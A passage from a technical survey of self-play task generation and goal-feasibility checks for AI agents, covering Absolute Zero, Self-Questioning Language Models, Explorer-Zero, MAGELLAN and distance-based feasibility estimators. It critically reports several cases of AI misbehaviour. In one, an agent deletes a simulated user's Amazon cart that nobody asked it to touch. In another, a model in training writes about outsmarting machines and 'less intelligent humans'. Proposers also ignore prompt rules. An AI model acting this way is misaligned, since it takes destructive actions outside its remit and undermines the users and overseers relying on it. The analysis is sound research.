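- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that produces it. Any list with a range of 5 will do.
- In induction, the solver sees some input–output pairs and a short description, and has to write the program. Further pairs, which it hasn't seen, test the result.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier tasks and has to write a program and an input that differ from them. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. Python then runs the code. A new program has to pass three checks:

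1. It runs without an error and returns something.
2. It doesn't use any module on a list of banned ones.
3. It gives the same output when Python runs it a second time.

A proposal that passes goes into a store of tasks, from which the proposer later draws examples and the solver can draw practice.

To find out how hard a task is, the same model tries to solve it eight times. If $\bar r$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the proposer's learnability reward is

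$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a task solved in 2 of 8 attempts, $\bar r=0.25$ and the proposer's reward is 0.75. One success in eight would give a reward of 0.875, and no successes would give 0. The proposer gets −1 for a proposal that fails the checks. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. Both sets of rewards then update the same weights, and the loop repeats.

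The reward jumps from its maximum to zero at the point where the solver stops succeeding, so it matters how many attempts go into the estimate. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the proposer's average reward over many such tasks is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8.$$

The second term is the chance that all eight attempts fail, in which case the proposer loses a reward that would otherwise have been 1. The expression peaks at about $p=0.26$, so the proposer gains most from tasks that the solver completes about one time in four. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to about 0.06. Raising the number of attempts just to get a more precise estimate would therefore also reward the proposer for aiming at much harder tasks.

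The learnability reward trains the proposer, but only the three checks can keep a task out of the store. A task that passes them is stored even if it earned no reward, much as Goal GAN's ant attempted goals outside its difficulty band.

The second of those checks is the loop's one rule about harm, and it covers only harm to the machine that runs the code. Some of the banned modules could start other programs or read the computer's settings. Others, such as those for random numbers and dates, would make outputs vary.

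A program can pass all three checks and still be pointless. According to the model's description, one program it proposed reconstructs a matrix from a jumbled list. But the code uses only the list's length, and its last step, labelled a transformation, changes nothing. Predicting the program's output may still be decent practice in reading code, which is the purpose of the loop.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model in this way. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practiced only on coding tasks, and its average over three coding benchmarks rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Overall, it scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected.

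Zhao and colleagues also report that a model they were training from Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that the method still needs human oversight. A few odd passages are weak evidence about what a model will do, but nothing in the training loop would discourage them, because the rewards depend on whether code runs, answers match and the format is right.

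### Voting on the answer

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop designed to work even when no program can supply the right answer, as with word problems. A person writes one prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems with up to two unknowns. The proposer writes a question, the solver answers it four times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The solver gets a reward for each answer that agrees with the majority. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 if they are all the same or all different.

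For programming, the proposer writes five tests along with the problem. The solver's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes, and the proposer gets a reward of 1 if the program passes some of the tests but not all.

| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 60.0% |
| Codeforces programming problems | 32.0% | 39.1% |

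These figures are averages over three runs of small, 3-billion-parameter models. Chen and colleagues used each run's best score on the test set, which slightly overstates the trained models' performance. They also trained a version in which they rewarded the solver only for formatting its answer correctly. It reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations, so most of the gain on the equations may have come from formatting or from practice that had little to do with the vote.

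The vote tests only whether the answers agree, and they can differ for reasons other than the question's difficulty. If a question is ambiguous and the four answers split two against two, the proposer gets its full reward. The programming version has a similar flaw. If one of the proposer's five tests is wrong, a perfect program passes only the other four, and the proposer earns a reward of 1 because of its own error.

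The arithmetic questions show how this can happen. The proposer began with 563 + 247 − 189, and by step 20 it had moved on to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The division leaves a fraction, which the solver drops in the printed example, answering 235 when the value is about 235.7. If most of the solver's attempts do the same, the vote labels 235 as correct. R-Zero, another proposer–solver system, also takes its labels from a vote.

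Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no safeguard to ensure that the questions are "reasonable, safe, relevant, or interesting". They suggest having a language model score questions for these qualities. Without such scoring, the only control is the topic prompt, which works fairly well for arithmetic, where it's hard to think of a harmful question.

### A proposer that does the task first

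Tasks in a household or on someone's accounts are harder to generate, because the proposer often can't tell at the start what is possible. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026), the proposer finds out by acting. It looks around, announces a task and carries it out, and it can mark subtasks as complete along the way. The software saves the state of the world at each of these points and at the end, then resets the world and gives the solver only the written task. The solver succeeds if its changes to the world match the proposer's. If it fails, it still gets partial credit for any saved subtask states it reached.

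Rules then discard a task if it has no written description, if two of its subtasks are duplicates, or if the description mentions an app or object that the proposer never interacted with. On AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for activities such as shopping and payments, about 45% of proposals passed early in training and around 80% later.

Like Absolute Zero, Explorer-Zero estimates difficulty from eight attempts, but its difficulty reward, $1-|2\hat p-1|$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction that succeed, favours tasks the solver completes half the time:

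| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | Explorer-Zero, difficulty only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty is only part of the proposer's reward, however. Each subtask adds 0.3, and so does each different kind of action, which on AppWorld means each app. A task with two subtasks in two apps therefore earns 1.2 from these bonuses even if the solver never succeeds, which is more than any task can earn for its difficulty. A description saying that such a system "rewards intermediate difficulty" may leave out other parts of the reward.

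Training on self-made tasks raised success on ALFWorld, a text-based household, from 17% to 85%. The best other method that used no human-written tasks reached 66%, and training on human-written tasks reached 96%. On AppWorld, a 30-billion-parameter model went from 25% to 60%, close to the 63% it reached with human-written tasks. Training on self-made tasks first and human-written ones afterwards gave 69%. Having the proposer act before it writes a task seems to matter a good deal. When it had to write tasks from a description of the environment alone, and a vote supplied the target state, success on AppWorld was 29%. With tasks that the proposer had carried out, but no subtasks, it was 46%.

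In Explorer-Zero, the proposer does each task before submitting it, which is better evidence that the task is valid than any vote. But this also means that the proposer acts before any rule can reject the task. In one AppWorld run, it looked through a simulated user's Amazon account, found a cart with a listed cost of 8,390.70, deleted everything in it and created a reminder to "Review high-cost Amazon purchases". It then submitted this as a task. Nobody had asked it to empty the cart. On a live account, the items would have been gone before the filter ran, and the filter has no rule that would have rejected the task.

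Liu and colleagues write that their checks measure completion, "not whether a task is safe or appropriate", and that using the method outside a benchmark would require human oversight and limits on what the agent may do. The method also depends on resetting the environment after each attempt, so it can't be used on the live web.

### Well formed, solvable and suitably hard

Papers on self-play often call a task "valid" or "verified" when it has passed one of three different tests. The tests are easiest to tell apart using $P(\text{success}\mid g,\pi,s)$, the probability used earlier to define validity and feasibility.

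- A task is well formed if this probability means something. There has to be a way to decide what counts as success, and the wording has to tell the solver what to aim for. "Make the kitchen nicer" fails.
- A task is solvable if it is valid in the earlier sense. "Slice the potato without touching anything" is clear enough but fails here.
- A task is suitably hard if the probability for the present solver lies in the range that the designer wants. "Open the fridge" fails once the agent has learned to do it.

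A task that passes one test may still fail others. The cart task is solvable, since the proposer had just done it. But the proposer put its reminder in the Inbox project and left this out of the final wording. A solver could follow the instructions but choose another project, and would then probably fail the comparison.

| System | Well formed | Solvable | Suitably hard | Worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
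| LMA3 | A model judges success | The goal, or each part of it, has worked before | No test | Prompt favours interesting goals |
| Absolute Zero | Code runs and repeats its output | Running the code supplies an answer | Eight attempts | Banned modules only |
| Self-Questioning, maths | No test | No test | Partial agreement among four answers | Topic set in the prompt |
| Self-Questioning, programming | Proposer must supply tests | No test | Program passes some tests | Topic set in the prompt |
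| Explorer-Zero | Items named in the task appear in the proposer's run | Proposer has done it | Eight attempts, plus bonuses | Prompt favours plausible or interesting tasks |

All three tests check only whether a task is achievable. They ask whether the probability that the agent will complete it is defined, whether it can be above zero, and how large it is now. If "move every item in my cart to my wish list" and "delete every item in my cart" are equally clear and equally hard, the tests can't distinguish between them.

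Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of such methods, that self-generated experience helps only when tasks remain "diverse, solvable, and relevant". These systems measure relevance in one way, by testing the trained model on benchmarks that people chose. A good score is evidence that the practice as a whole was worthwhile, but it comes after training and doesn't show which of the proposer's thousands of tasks were useful.

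### What a pretrained proposer brings

A fair objection is that a language model tends to suggest things people do, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Explorer-Zero's proposers made playlists, put away spoons and scheduled a weekly mental health check-in. A random search through the same apps would hardly ever produce anything so sensible.

This tendency accounts for much of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding the proposer and trained only the solver, a 7-billion-parameter model's score still rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 under the full method. The proposer's weights still changed, because it shares them with the solver, but it was not trained to propose better tasks. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, accuracy on multiplication rose from 79.1% to 93.4% even when the proposer was never updated. The updates mattered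 more on programming, where accuracy was 34.3% without them and 39.1% with them.

But the model has learned what people write about, which includes wasting food. Its preferences are also easy to change. When Colas and colleagues replaced eleven sample goals in their relabelling prompt with more elaborate ones, the agent collected a much more varied set of goals.

In statistical terms, the pretrained proposer is a prior over goals: it makes some goals likely and others unlikely before any training on the solver's results. A filter rules goals out. The difference matters once training starts. If training rewards the proposer by $R(g)$ and penalises it for moving away from the pretrained model, the best it can do in the long run is to propose goals with probability

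$$\pi^*(g)\ \propto\ \pi_0(g)\,e^{R(g)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the pretrained model's probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out 99 times as likely to propose a certain useful chore as a certain pointless puzzle. The solver manages the chore in 7 of 8 attempts and the puzzle in 2 of 8, so under Absolute Zero's rule they earn 0.125 and 0.75. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds in favour of the puzzle by $e^{6.25}$, or about 518, and the puzzle ends up about five times as likely as the chore. A filter that rejected the puzzle would multiply its probability by zero, and no reward could bring it back.

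Real training runs stop long before this limit, but the penalty does little to keep them from reaching it. Zhao and colleagues use no penalty, while Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both give it a weight of 0.001.

Proposals drift in these experiments. Absolute Zero's programs became more complex during training, although the reward has no explicit term for complexity, and Zhao and colleagues note that the proposer often made code look more convoluted than its function required. This is roughly what one would expect if convoluted code makes a solver fail more often.

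Explorer-Zero is a clearer case because its designers wrote down which tasks they preferred. In their AppWorld prompt, they instruct the proposer to choose tasks a user might plausibly request, and they describe tasks that span two apps as the most valuable kind. The reward also includes a bonus for each app. Yet the share of tasks that used more than one app fell from 27% to 18% during training. Liu and colleagues don't establish why. Perhaps it was easier to finish tasks and mark subtasks within one app.

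The same prompt includes a rule against counting logging in as a subtask. In one of the printed runs the proposer did so anyway, and the filter accepted the proposal because none of its rules covers this. An instruction like "propose only tasks that the user would want" is also unenforced unless something checks the result. An auditor who wants to know how much of the pretrained model's good sense remains should therefore read proposals from the end of training, since those from the first day still mostly reflect that model.

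## Training a check on whether a goal can be achieved

The simplest way to find out whether an agent can achieve a goal is to have it try, as Goal GAN, Absolute Zero and Explorer-Zero all do. But attempts take time, and the agent has to act before the check is complete. Researchers have also trained networks to predict from the agent's past experience whether it would succeed. These networks can rate goals the agent has never tried, though their accuracy depends heavily on what that experience contains.

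### Counting successes

Suppose an agent tries a goal $k$ times and its true success rate is $p$. If the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly $s$ successes is

$$P(s\mid p)=\binom{k}{s}p^{s}(1-p)^{k-s}.$$

The chance that every attempt fails is therefore $(1-p)^k$. With $p=0.1$ and $k=8$, this is $0.9^8\approx0.43$, so an agent that achieves a goal one time in ten fails all eight attempts about 43% of the time.

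| True success rate | Chance that 8 attempts all fail | Chance that 32 attempts all fail | Attempts needed to bring this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 72% | 299 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 19% | 59 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 3% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 6% | under 0.1% | 9 |

The error mostly affects hard goals that the agent could still learn. *MulFeRL* (2026) points out that language models often fail every attempt at the tasks on which they most need to improve. Counting can also cause the opposite error, as when Goal GAN approves a nearly hopeless goal after one lucky success.

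A common filter, which Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, drops every task that the model solves in none or all of its $k$ attempts. *VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on training agents to analyse data, keeps only tasks with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.8.

A count of zero also doesn't show why the agent failed. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 computer tasks that no agent had passed honestly. For 85 of them, the reference solution passes, so the task is possible, even though agents had failed one of these in all 33 trials. For the others, the reference solution or the scoring program may be broken, or the task may depend on a service that the agent can't reach. A leaderboard shows 0% in every case. Repeated failure therefore can't prove that a goal is invalid, although one success by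 anyone would prove that it's valid.

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on training a language model, describes such cases as "effectively impossible under the current rollout budget", where a rollout is one attempt. A verifier's log should likewise record "no success in eight attempts" instead of "impossible".

The verifier should also keep the counts of successes and failures, not just the success rate. In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) look for tasks on which a group of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures, since their training method learns nothing from a group with identical results. If the model succeeds at a rate $p$, the chance of a mixed group is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. For a task on which the model is known to succeed half the time, this is 0.992. If nothing is known about the task, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the best single guess is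 still 0.5, but the chance of a mixed group averages only 0.778. A verifier that stores only "0.5" for both tasks can't distinguish the one with a known success rate from the one that nobody has tried.

Sha and colleagues get their first estimates from a smaller model, which answers each question 16 times. They give those 16 answers only about the weight of four because they come from a different model. Compared with starting from no information, this cut the share of uninformative groups in the first ten training steps by 55%, although final accuracy was about the same.

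Designers can also save attempts by reusing the results of ordinary training. Qu and colleagues keep a running estimate for each task and use it to choose the next tasks. Their method matched the performance of one that tests a large pool of candidates at every step, with 21% as many attempts. But *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) points out that separate estimates for each task may share no information between tasks and may lag behind a model that keeps changing. This matters more for an autotelic agent, whose goal generator may propose goals that the agent has never tried and so has no results to estimate from.

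### Predicting success from past outcomes

Asking a language model agent for its chance of success is a simple check, but the answers tend to be too optimistic. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports a test on 1,140 Python tasks in which every model overestimated its success rate before it started. Agents can also be overconfident after they finish. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one agent that reviewed its completed work predicted a 77% success rate when the actual rate was 22%.

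Training an agent on the real outcomes of its attempts helps it predict whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent in a text-based household for stating confidence that matched how its attempts turned out. Its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, but a goal filter mainly needs to identify tasks the agent will fail.

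MAGELLAN, the system that predicts learning progress for language-model agents, trains a separate predictor. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) tested it on a text world called Little-Zoo, where each goal combines an instruction with a scene. If the instruction is to grow a lion and the scene contains water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion, the agent has to water the seed, feed the plant to the cow and then feed the cow to the lion, which takes at least ten actions. Without the water, the goal is impossible. In the experiments, 80% of goals were impossible, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

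The predictor is a copy of the agent's language model with a small network on top. It receives the goal and scene as text and outputs a number $C_\theta(g)$ between 0 and 1, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. The software stores the goal and outcome $r$ of the latest 5,000 attempts, with $r=1$ for success and $r=0$ for failure, and trains the predictor to minimise the cross-entropy loss

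$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\mathbb E\big[\,r\log C_\theta(g)+(1-r)\log(1-C_\theta(g))\,\big].$$

If the predictor outputs 0.2, the loss is $-\ln 0.2\approx1.61$ when the agent succeeds and $-\ln0.8\approx0.22$ when it fails. Over ten attempts with two successes, the average loss is lowest when the prediction is 0.2, so training moves predictions towards the true success rate. Because similar goals have similar representations inside the language model, training on an attempt at one goal also changes the predictions for similar ones.

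To estimate learning progress, MAGELLAN keeps old copies of the predictor's weights and compares the current prediction with that of an older copy:

$$\widehat{\text{ALP}}(g)=\big|\,C_{\theta_t}(g)-C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\,\big|.$$

ALP stands for absolute learning progress, $t$ for the current version and $N$ for how many versions back the comparison goes. If the old copy's estimate for a goal is 0.10 and the current one's is 0.35, the estimated progress is 0.25, even if the agent has never tried that goal. The agent picks some goals at random, a share that falls from 100% at the start to 20%, and picks the rest in proportion to their estimated progress.

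Gaven and colleagues trained agents on 25,000 goals for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help that reached at least 90% success on every type of possible goal. A method that used expert-defined groups of goals learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in their own group.

The most important test of a filter is how accurately it predicts success on goals outside the training set. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual success rates on these goals.

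| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Records pooled in expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The perfect score in the bottom row is accidental, because a method with separate records predicts 0 for any goal it hasn't tried, and the agents trained with that method never learned to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN's error of 0.30 is more informative. Its predictions for the hardest goals were too high because the agent's skill carried over to new carnivore goals less well than predicted.

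The predictor picked up some of the reasons why goals are impossible. By the end of training, its internal representation grouped many impossible goals by the missing object, such as water. But it learned to separate hard goals from impossible ones only gradually. After the agent had mastered grasping, goals about growing animals were still mixed in with the impossible ones, probably because both kinds had produced only failures. The agent could still get to the hard goals because MAGELLAN ranks goals without rejecting any, and at least a fifth of the choices were random. Turning such a predictor into a filter with a cut-off removes that protection.

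Estimating progress from past performance has a related weakness, because the estimate is about zero for a goal the agent has always failed. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes also asking a language model whether practice on a task the agent performs badly is likely to help, and what else that practice would improve.

### Predicting how many steps a goal will take

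A success rate leaves out how long the agent needs. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) trained a check that predicts this too. (Mingde Zhao is not the Zhao of Absolute Zero.) They built it for agents that plan by imagining future situations, called targets. A generator proposes the targets, and the agent uses them as intermediate goals or as imaginary experience to learn from. Generators sometimes propose situations that can't happen, and an agent that trusts them will make plans that can't work.

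Let $D_\pi(s,g)$ be the number of steps that an agent with policy $\pi$ takes to reach target $g$ for the first time from state $s$. The $\tau$-feasibility of the target is the chance that the agent gets there within $\tau$ steps:

$$P\big(D_\pi(s,g)\le\tau\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}P\big(D_\pi(s,g)=t\big).$$

This is the earlier definition of feasibility with a deadline added. Zhao and colleagues call a target "$\tau$-feasible" if the chance of reaching it by the deadline is above zero, so the term also covers targets that an agent will almost never reach in time.

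Their main test world is a small grid with a sword, a shield, a monster and patches of lava. The agent has to collect both items before it approaches the monster, and stepping into lava ends the episode. It can't put an item down once it has picked it up. Suppose the agent has just taken the sword and hasn't yet found the shield. The generator might propose:

- a reachable target, such as standing beside the shield with the sword in hand;
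- a target that was never possible, such as a grid with no agent in it, or one in which lava surrounds the agent on every side;
- a target that is no longer possible, such as any situation in which the sword still lies on the ground.

In the paper and its code, these are G.0, G.1 and G.2. A list of banned goals can't handle targets that are no longer possible, because the same targets were possible earlier in the episode and will be possible again in the next one. The check therefore needs both the target and the agent's current state as inputs.

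It learns from single recorded steps. When the agent has moved from $s$ to $s'$, the distance from $s$ should be one more than the distance from $s'$:

$$D_\pi(s,g)\leftarrow 1+D_\pi(s',g),$$

$$D_\pi(s',g)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s' \text{ satisfies } g,\\ \infty & \text{if the episode ends at } s' \text{ without satisfying } g.\end{cases}$$

In all other cases, the right-hand side uses the network's current estimate for $s'$. In a corridor with the target at one end, the square next to the target gets the value $1+0=1$, the next one back gets $1+1=2$, and so on along the corridor.

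When the agent can't reach a target, the estimates keep rising. Suppose two neighbouring squares both start with an estimate of 4. Stepping from the first square to the second raises the first to 5, stepping back raises the second to 6, and the next step raises the first to 7. The rise continues because no state satisfies the target, so no zero ever enters the calculation. If the agent walks into lava, the estimate for the square it came from goes straight towards infinity. Nobody has to label the target as impossible. The software needs only a success detector, which tests whether a given state satisfies a given target.

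Since outcomes can vary, the network outputs a histogram instead of a single distance. Each bar gives the probability of arriving in exactly that number of steps, and the last bar collects everything longer, including never. Here is an invented example with five bars:

| Steps to reach the target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
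| Chance of arriving by then | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | can't be read off |

The bottom row is the $\tau$-feasibility for each deadline. The same network can serve systems with different deadlines. A system that checks whether the target can come next should reject it, because the chance is only 2%, while a planner that allows three steps might accept it at 50%.

The check can't reliably distinguish distant goals from impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues used 16 bars, but crossing their 12-by-12 grid from corner to corner takes at least 22 moves. The check would therefore put nearly all the probability in the last bar both for a target in the far corner and for a target that can't exist. This does little harm to a planner looking for a nearby intermediate target, but someone who takes the same output to mean that a goal is impossible will reject distant goals that the agent could achieve.

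### Training on goals that the agent can't reach

The update rule works only for the kinds of target that appear in the training data. These usually come from hindsight relabelling, which pairs each recorded step with a state that the agent reached in the same episode. Every target is therefore a real state, and if the software uses only states from later in the episode, the agent also reached each one from that step. The network has no examples of a grid without an agent, so its output for one is a guess, as with SVGG's success predictor in unfamiliar places. It may well output a short distance, since it has mostly learned to produce short distances, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

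Zhao and colleagues therefore mix three sources of targets:

| Source of the target | Share | What it adds | Weakness when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another state from the same episode | 50% | Accurate short distances | No targets that never existed; little about distant ones |
| A state from another episode of the same task | 25% | Distant targets and those no longer possible | Inefficient for short distances |
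| A fresh proposal from the generator | 25% | Targets that were never possible | Extra computation; may add little about reachable targets |

Suppose the agent took the shield first in one episode and the sword first in a later one. The software can pair a step from the later episode, when the agent holds only the sword, with a state from the earlier one, when it holds only the shield. No route leads from one to the other, so the estimated distance rises. The software handles the generator's proposals in the same way, taking an old step and estimating the distance as if the agent had been heading for the imagined target. The agent doesn't have to attempt the impossible goal, whereas MAGELLAN learns which goals are impossible by having the agent fail at them.

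When the network learns without attempts, its estimate of the distance to a target comes down only if a recorded step satisfies the target or the network generalises from similar targets that the agent has reached. Otherwise, a reachable target gets the same treatment as an impossible one. This was probably a small problem in these experiments, because training episodes could start from any square that didn't end the episode, with or without the items. The records therefore covered far more of each grid than they would have if the agent had always started in one place. But an autotelic agent that is meant to find new things to do will have gaps in its records around its most novel goals.

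The shares are also a compromise, because each training example used for a far-fetched target leaves one fewer for nearby targets, which matter most in planning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a thesis, presents the 50/25/25 mix as a default for designers who don't know in advance which kind of impossible target will dominate.

### Eight experiments

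Zhao and colleagues ran eight sets of experiments, each with 20 independent runs. Half used the sword-and-shield world. The other half used RandDistShift, a similar grid in which the agent only has to cross the lava field to a goal, so no target becomes impossible. Both worlds are small enough that the researchers could compute the true distances and measure the check's errors directly.

| System | How it uses the check | Result in both worlds |
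|---|---|---|
| Skipper, which plans over a network of imagined stepping stones | Cuts off stepping stones that it can't reach | Fewer impossible stepping stones chosen; better performance on new grids |
| LEAP, which searches for one sequence of stepping stones | Makes sequences with unreachable steps look long | Fewer impossible steps in its plans; better performance on new grids |
| Dyna, which learns from imagined single steps | Ignores an imagined next state if its one-step chance is below 5% | Better value estimates and performance on the training grids |
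| The check without a planning agent | Estimates distances to targets that cover up to five squares | Errors shrink as training goes on |

In the Skipper experiment, the agent trained on 50 sword-and-shield grids for 1.5 million steps. Around 3% of the generator's proposals had never been possible, and around 5% were no longer possible. Even low rates matter because a plan may depend on several proposals. If 8% of proposals are bad and each plan combines three at random, 22% of plans contain at least one bad step. LEAP is especially vulnerable because one impossible step ruins the whole sequence. It failed so often on the 12-by-12 sword-and-shield grid that Zhao and colleagues moved that experiment to an 8-by-8 grid.

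Zhao and colleagues then tested Skipper on 80 new grids, some with more lava than in training and some with less. The agent started as far as possible from the monster, with neither item. With the check, it chose impossible intermediate goals less often and defeated the monster more often. They plot the results as curves with 95% confidence intervals and describe the differences as significant.

Skipper already had its own distance estimator, learned alongside the rest of the agent. The new check's estimates were much more accurate for both kinds of impossible target, and also better for distant reachable ones. So having a feasibility estimator isn't enough, and an auditor should also ask which targets it was trained on.

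Varying the mix gave further evidence that the training data matters. The more generator proposals the mix contained, the less often Skipper pursued targets that had never been possible. Adding states from other episodes reduced how often it pursued targets that were no longer possible. Skipper performed best on new sword-and-shield grids with an even mix of states from the same episode and from others. On RandDistShift, where nothing becomes impossible along the way, it performed best when generated targets replaced the states from other episodes.

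Goals written in words usually describe many possible situations, so the experiments on targets that cover several squares are relevant to them. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a target is infeasible only if every situation in it is infeasible. "Put the cup on the shelf or the ceiling" therefore passes, because the cup can go on the shelf. A goal can pass the check without any indication of which situation the agent will bring about.

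A designer also has to decide what happens after a rejection. Dyna can skip an update, even if the check rejects a whole batch. An agent that needs a target to act can get another one from the generator or explore at random. Both are safer than ULEE's fallback of accepting any candidate.

The results outside gridworlds are much weaker. Zhao and colleagues added the check to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from imagined sequences, and tested it on Atari games. The gain was negligible after 100,000 steps of play. They suspect that DreamerV2's internal representation of the game was still changing too much for the check to keep up, but nobody has shown this, and they lacked the computing power for longer runs. They also name the reliance on gridworlds as a limitation and note that some planning agents have no test of whether they have reached a target.

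Testing for success would be a serious obstacle for agents that write their goals as sentences. On a grid, the software can compare two states exactly, but a fallible judge like LMA3's can give a false "yes", which puts a zero into the distance calculation. Suppose the judge wrongly reports success on 1% of steps, independently each time. An impossible goal would then appear to have a $1-0.99^{15}\approx14\%$ chance of success within 15 steps, and would pass a 5% cut-off.

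### What the task reward contributes

In all the experiments with planning agents, a separate part of the agent determined which targets were worth reaching. The agent got a reward for defeating the monster or reaching the goal, and it learned a value function $V$, an estimate of how much reward would follow from each state. Zhao and colleagues define the worth of a target as

$$U=r+\gamma^{m}\,V(s_m),\qquad m=\min(D_\pi(s,g),\tau).$$

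Here $r$ is the reward collected on the way, $s_m$ is the state where the agent ends up, and $\gamma$ is a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the agent can't reach the target, it ends up somewhere else, and a planner that assumes success will use the value of a state that the agent never reaches. The check is meant to prevent this by flagging values that the planner shouldn't use. The values themselves come from the task that the researchers set.

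An agent that invents its own goals may have no such task. If a designer took this check out of the planner and used it as the only filter on goals, $V$ would be gone and only the distance would remain. A patch of lava beside the agent is one step away and almost certainly reachable, so "step into the lava" would pass as easily as "pick up the shield".

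## Errors that appear when goals are selected by the check

A feasibility verifier can do well on a test set and still pass mostly goals that the agent can't achieve. A test set has a fixed mix of goals, but in use a generator supplies the goals, the verifier determines which ones the agent tries, and the results often become the verifier's next training data.

### When few proposals are achievable

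A verifier that accepts 95% of achievable goals and 5% of unachievable ones is right 95% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each. If a generator then proposes 1,000 goals, of which 10 are achievable, the verifier accepts on average 9.5 of the achievable goals and 49.5 of the 990 unachievable ones. About 84% of the 59 accepted goals are therefore unachievable.

If $b$ is the share of proposals that are achievable, the share of accepted goals that are unachievable is

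$$\frac{0.05(1-b)}{0.05(1-b)+0.95\,b}.$$

| Achievable share of proposals | Goals accepted per 1,000 | Unachievable share of accepted goals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5% |
| 20% | 230 | 17% |
| 10% | 140 | 32% |
| 1% | 59 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 51 | 98% |

The goals that Gaven and colleagues used to train MAGELLAN would fall in the 20% row. A generator rewarded for novelty will probably move down the table during a run, while the verifier's test accuracy stays the same.

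An acceptance rate in the logs close to the verifier's false-acceptance rate is a warning sign that few proposals are achievable. With these error rates, an acceptance rate $a$ implies that the achievable share of proposals is $b=(a-0.05)/0.90$, so a rate of 5.9% means that about 1% are achievable. This estimate works only if the error rates from the test set still hold. For generated tasks, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, suggests measuring more directly by running separate, human-written checks on a sample of the accepted tasks.

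Rejecting more of the unachievable goals helps much more than accepting more of the achievable ones. If the verifier accepted all 10 achievable goals, the share of accepted goals that are unachievable would only fall from 84% to 83%. Cutting the false acceptance rate from 5% to 0.5% would lower that share to 34%.

A generator can also submit the same bad goal repeatedly. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a judge with a one-in-four chance of accepting an invalid candidate. After three independent tries, the chance of at least one acceptance is about 58%. With a 5% chance per try, acceptance becomes more likely than not after 14 tries. Storing each verdict and applying it to reworded versions of the goal removes most of these extra chances.

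### Choosing the goals with the highest scores

Suppose an agent has 100 candidate goals, and its true success rate on every one is 0.3. It tries each goal eight times and picks the one with the best record. There is a 68% chance that the chosen goal has six or more successes, which puts its estimated success rate at 0.75 or higher. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest one favours goals whose trials went well by chance.

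Selecting goals by learning progress has the same problem, and using the absolute value of progress makes the problem worse. If the agent tries one of these goals eight times, learns nothing, and tries it eight more times, the two success rates will still differ by about 0.18 on average, and the selection rule will count that difference as progress.

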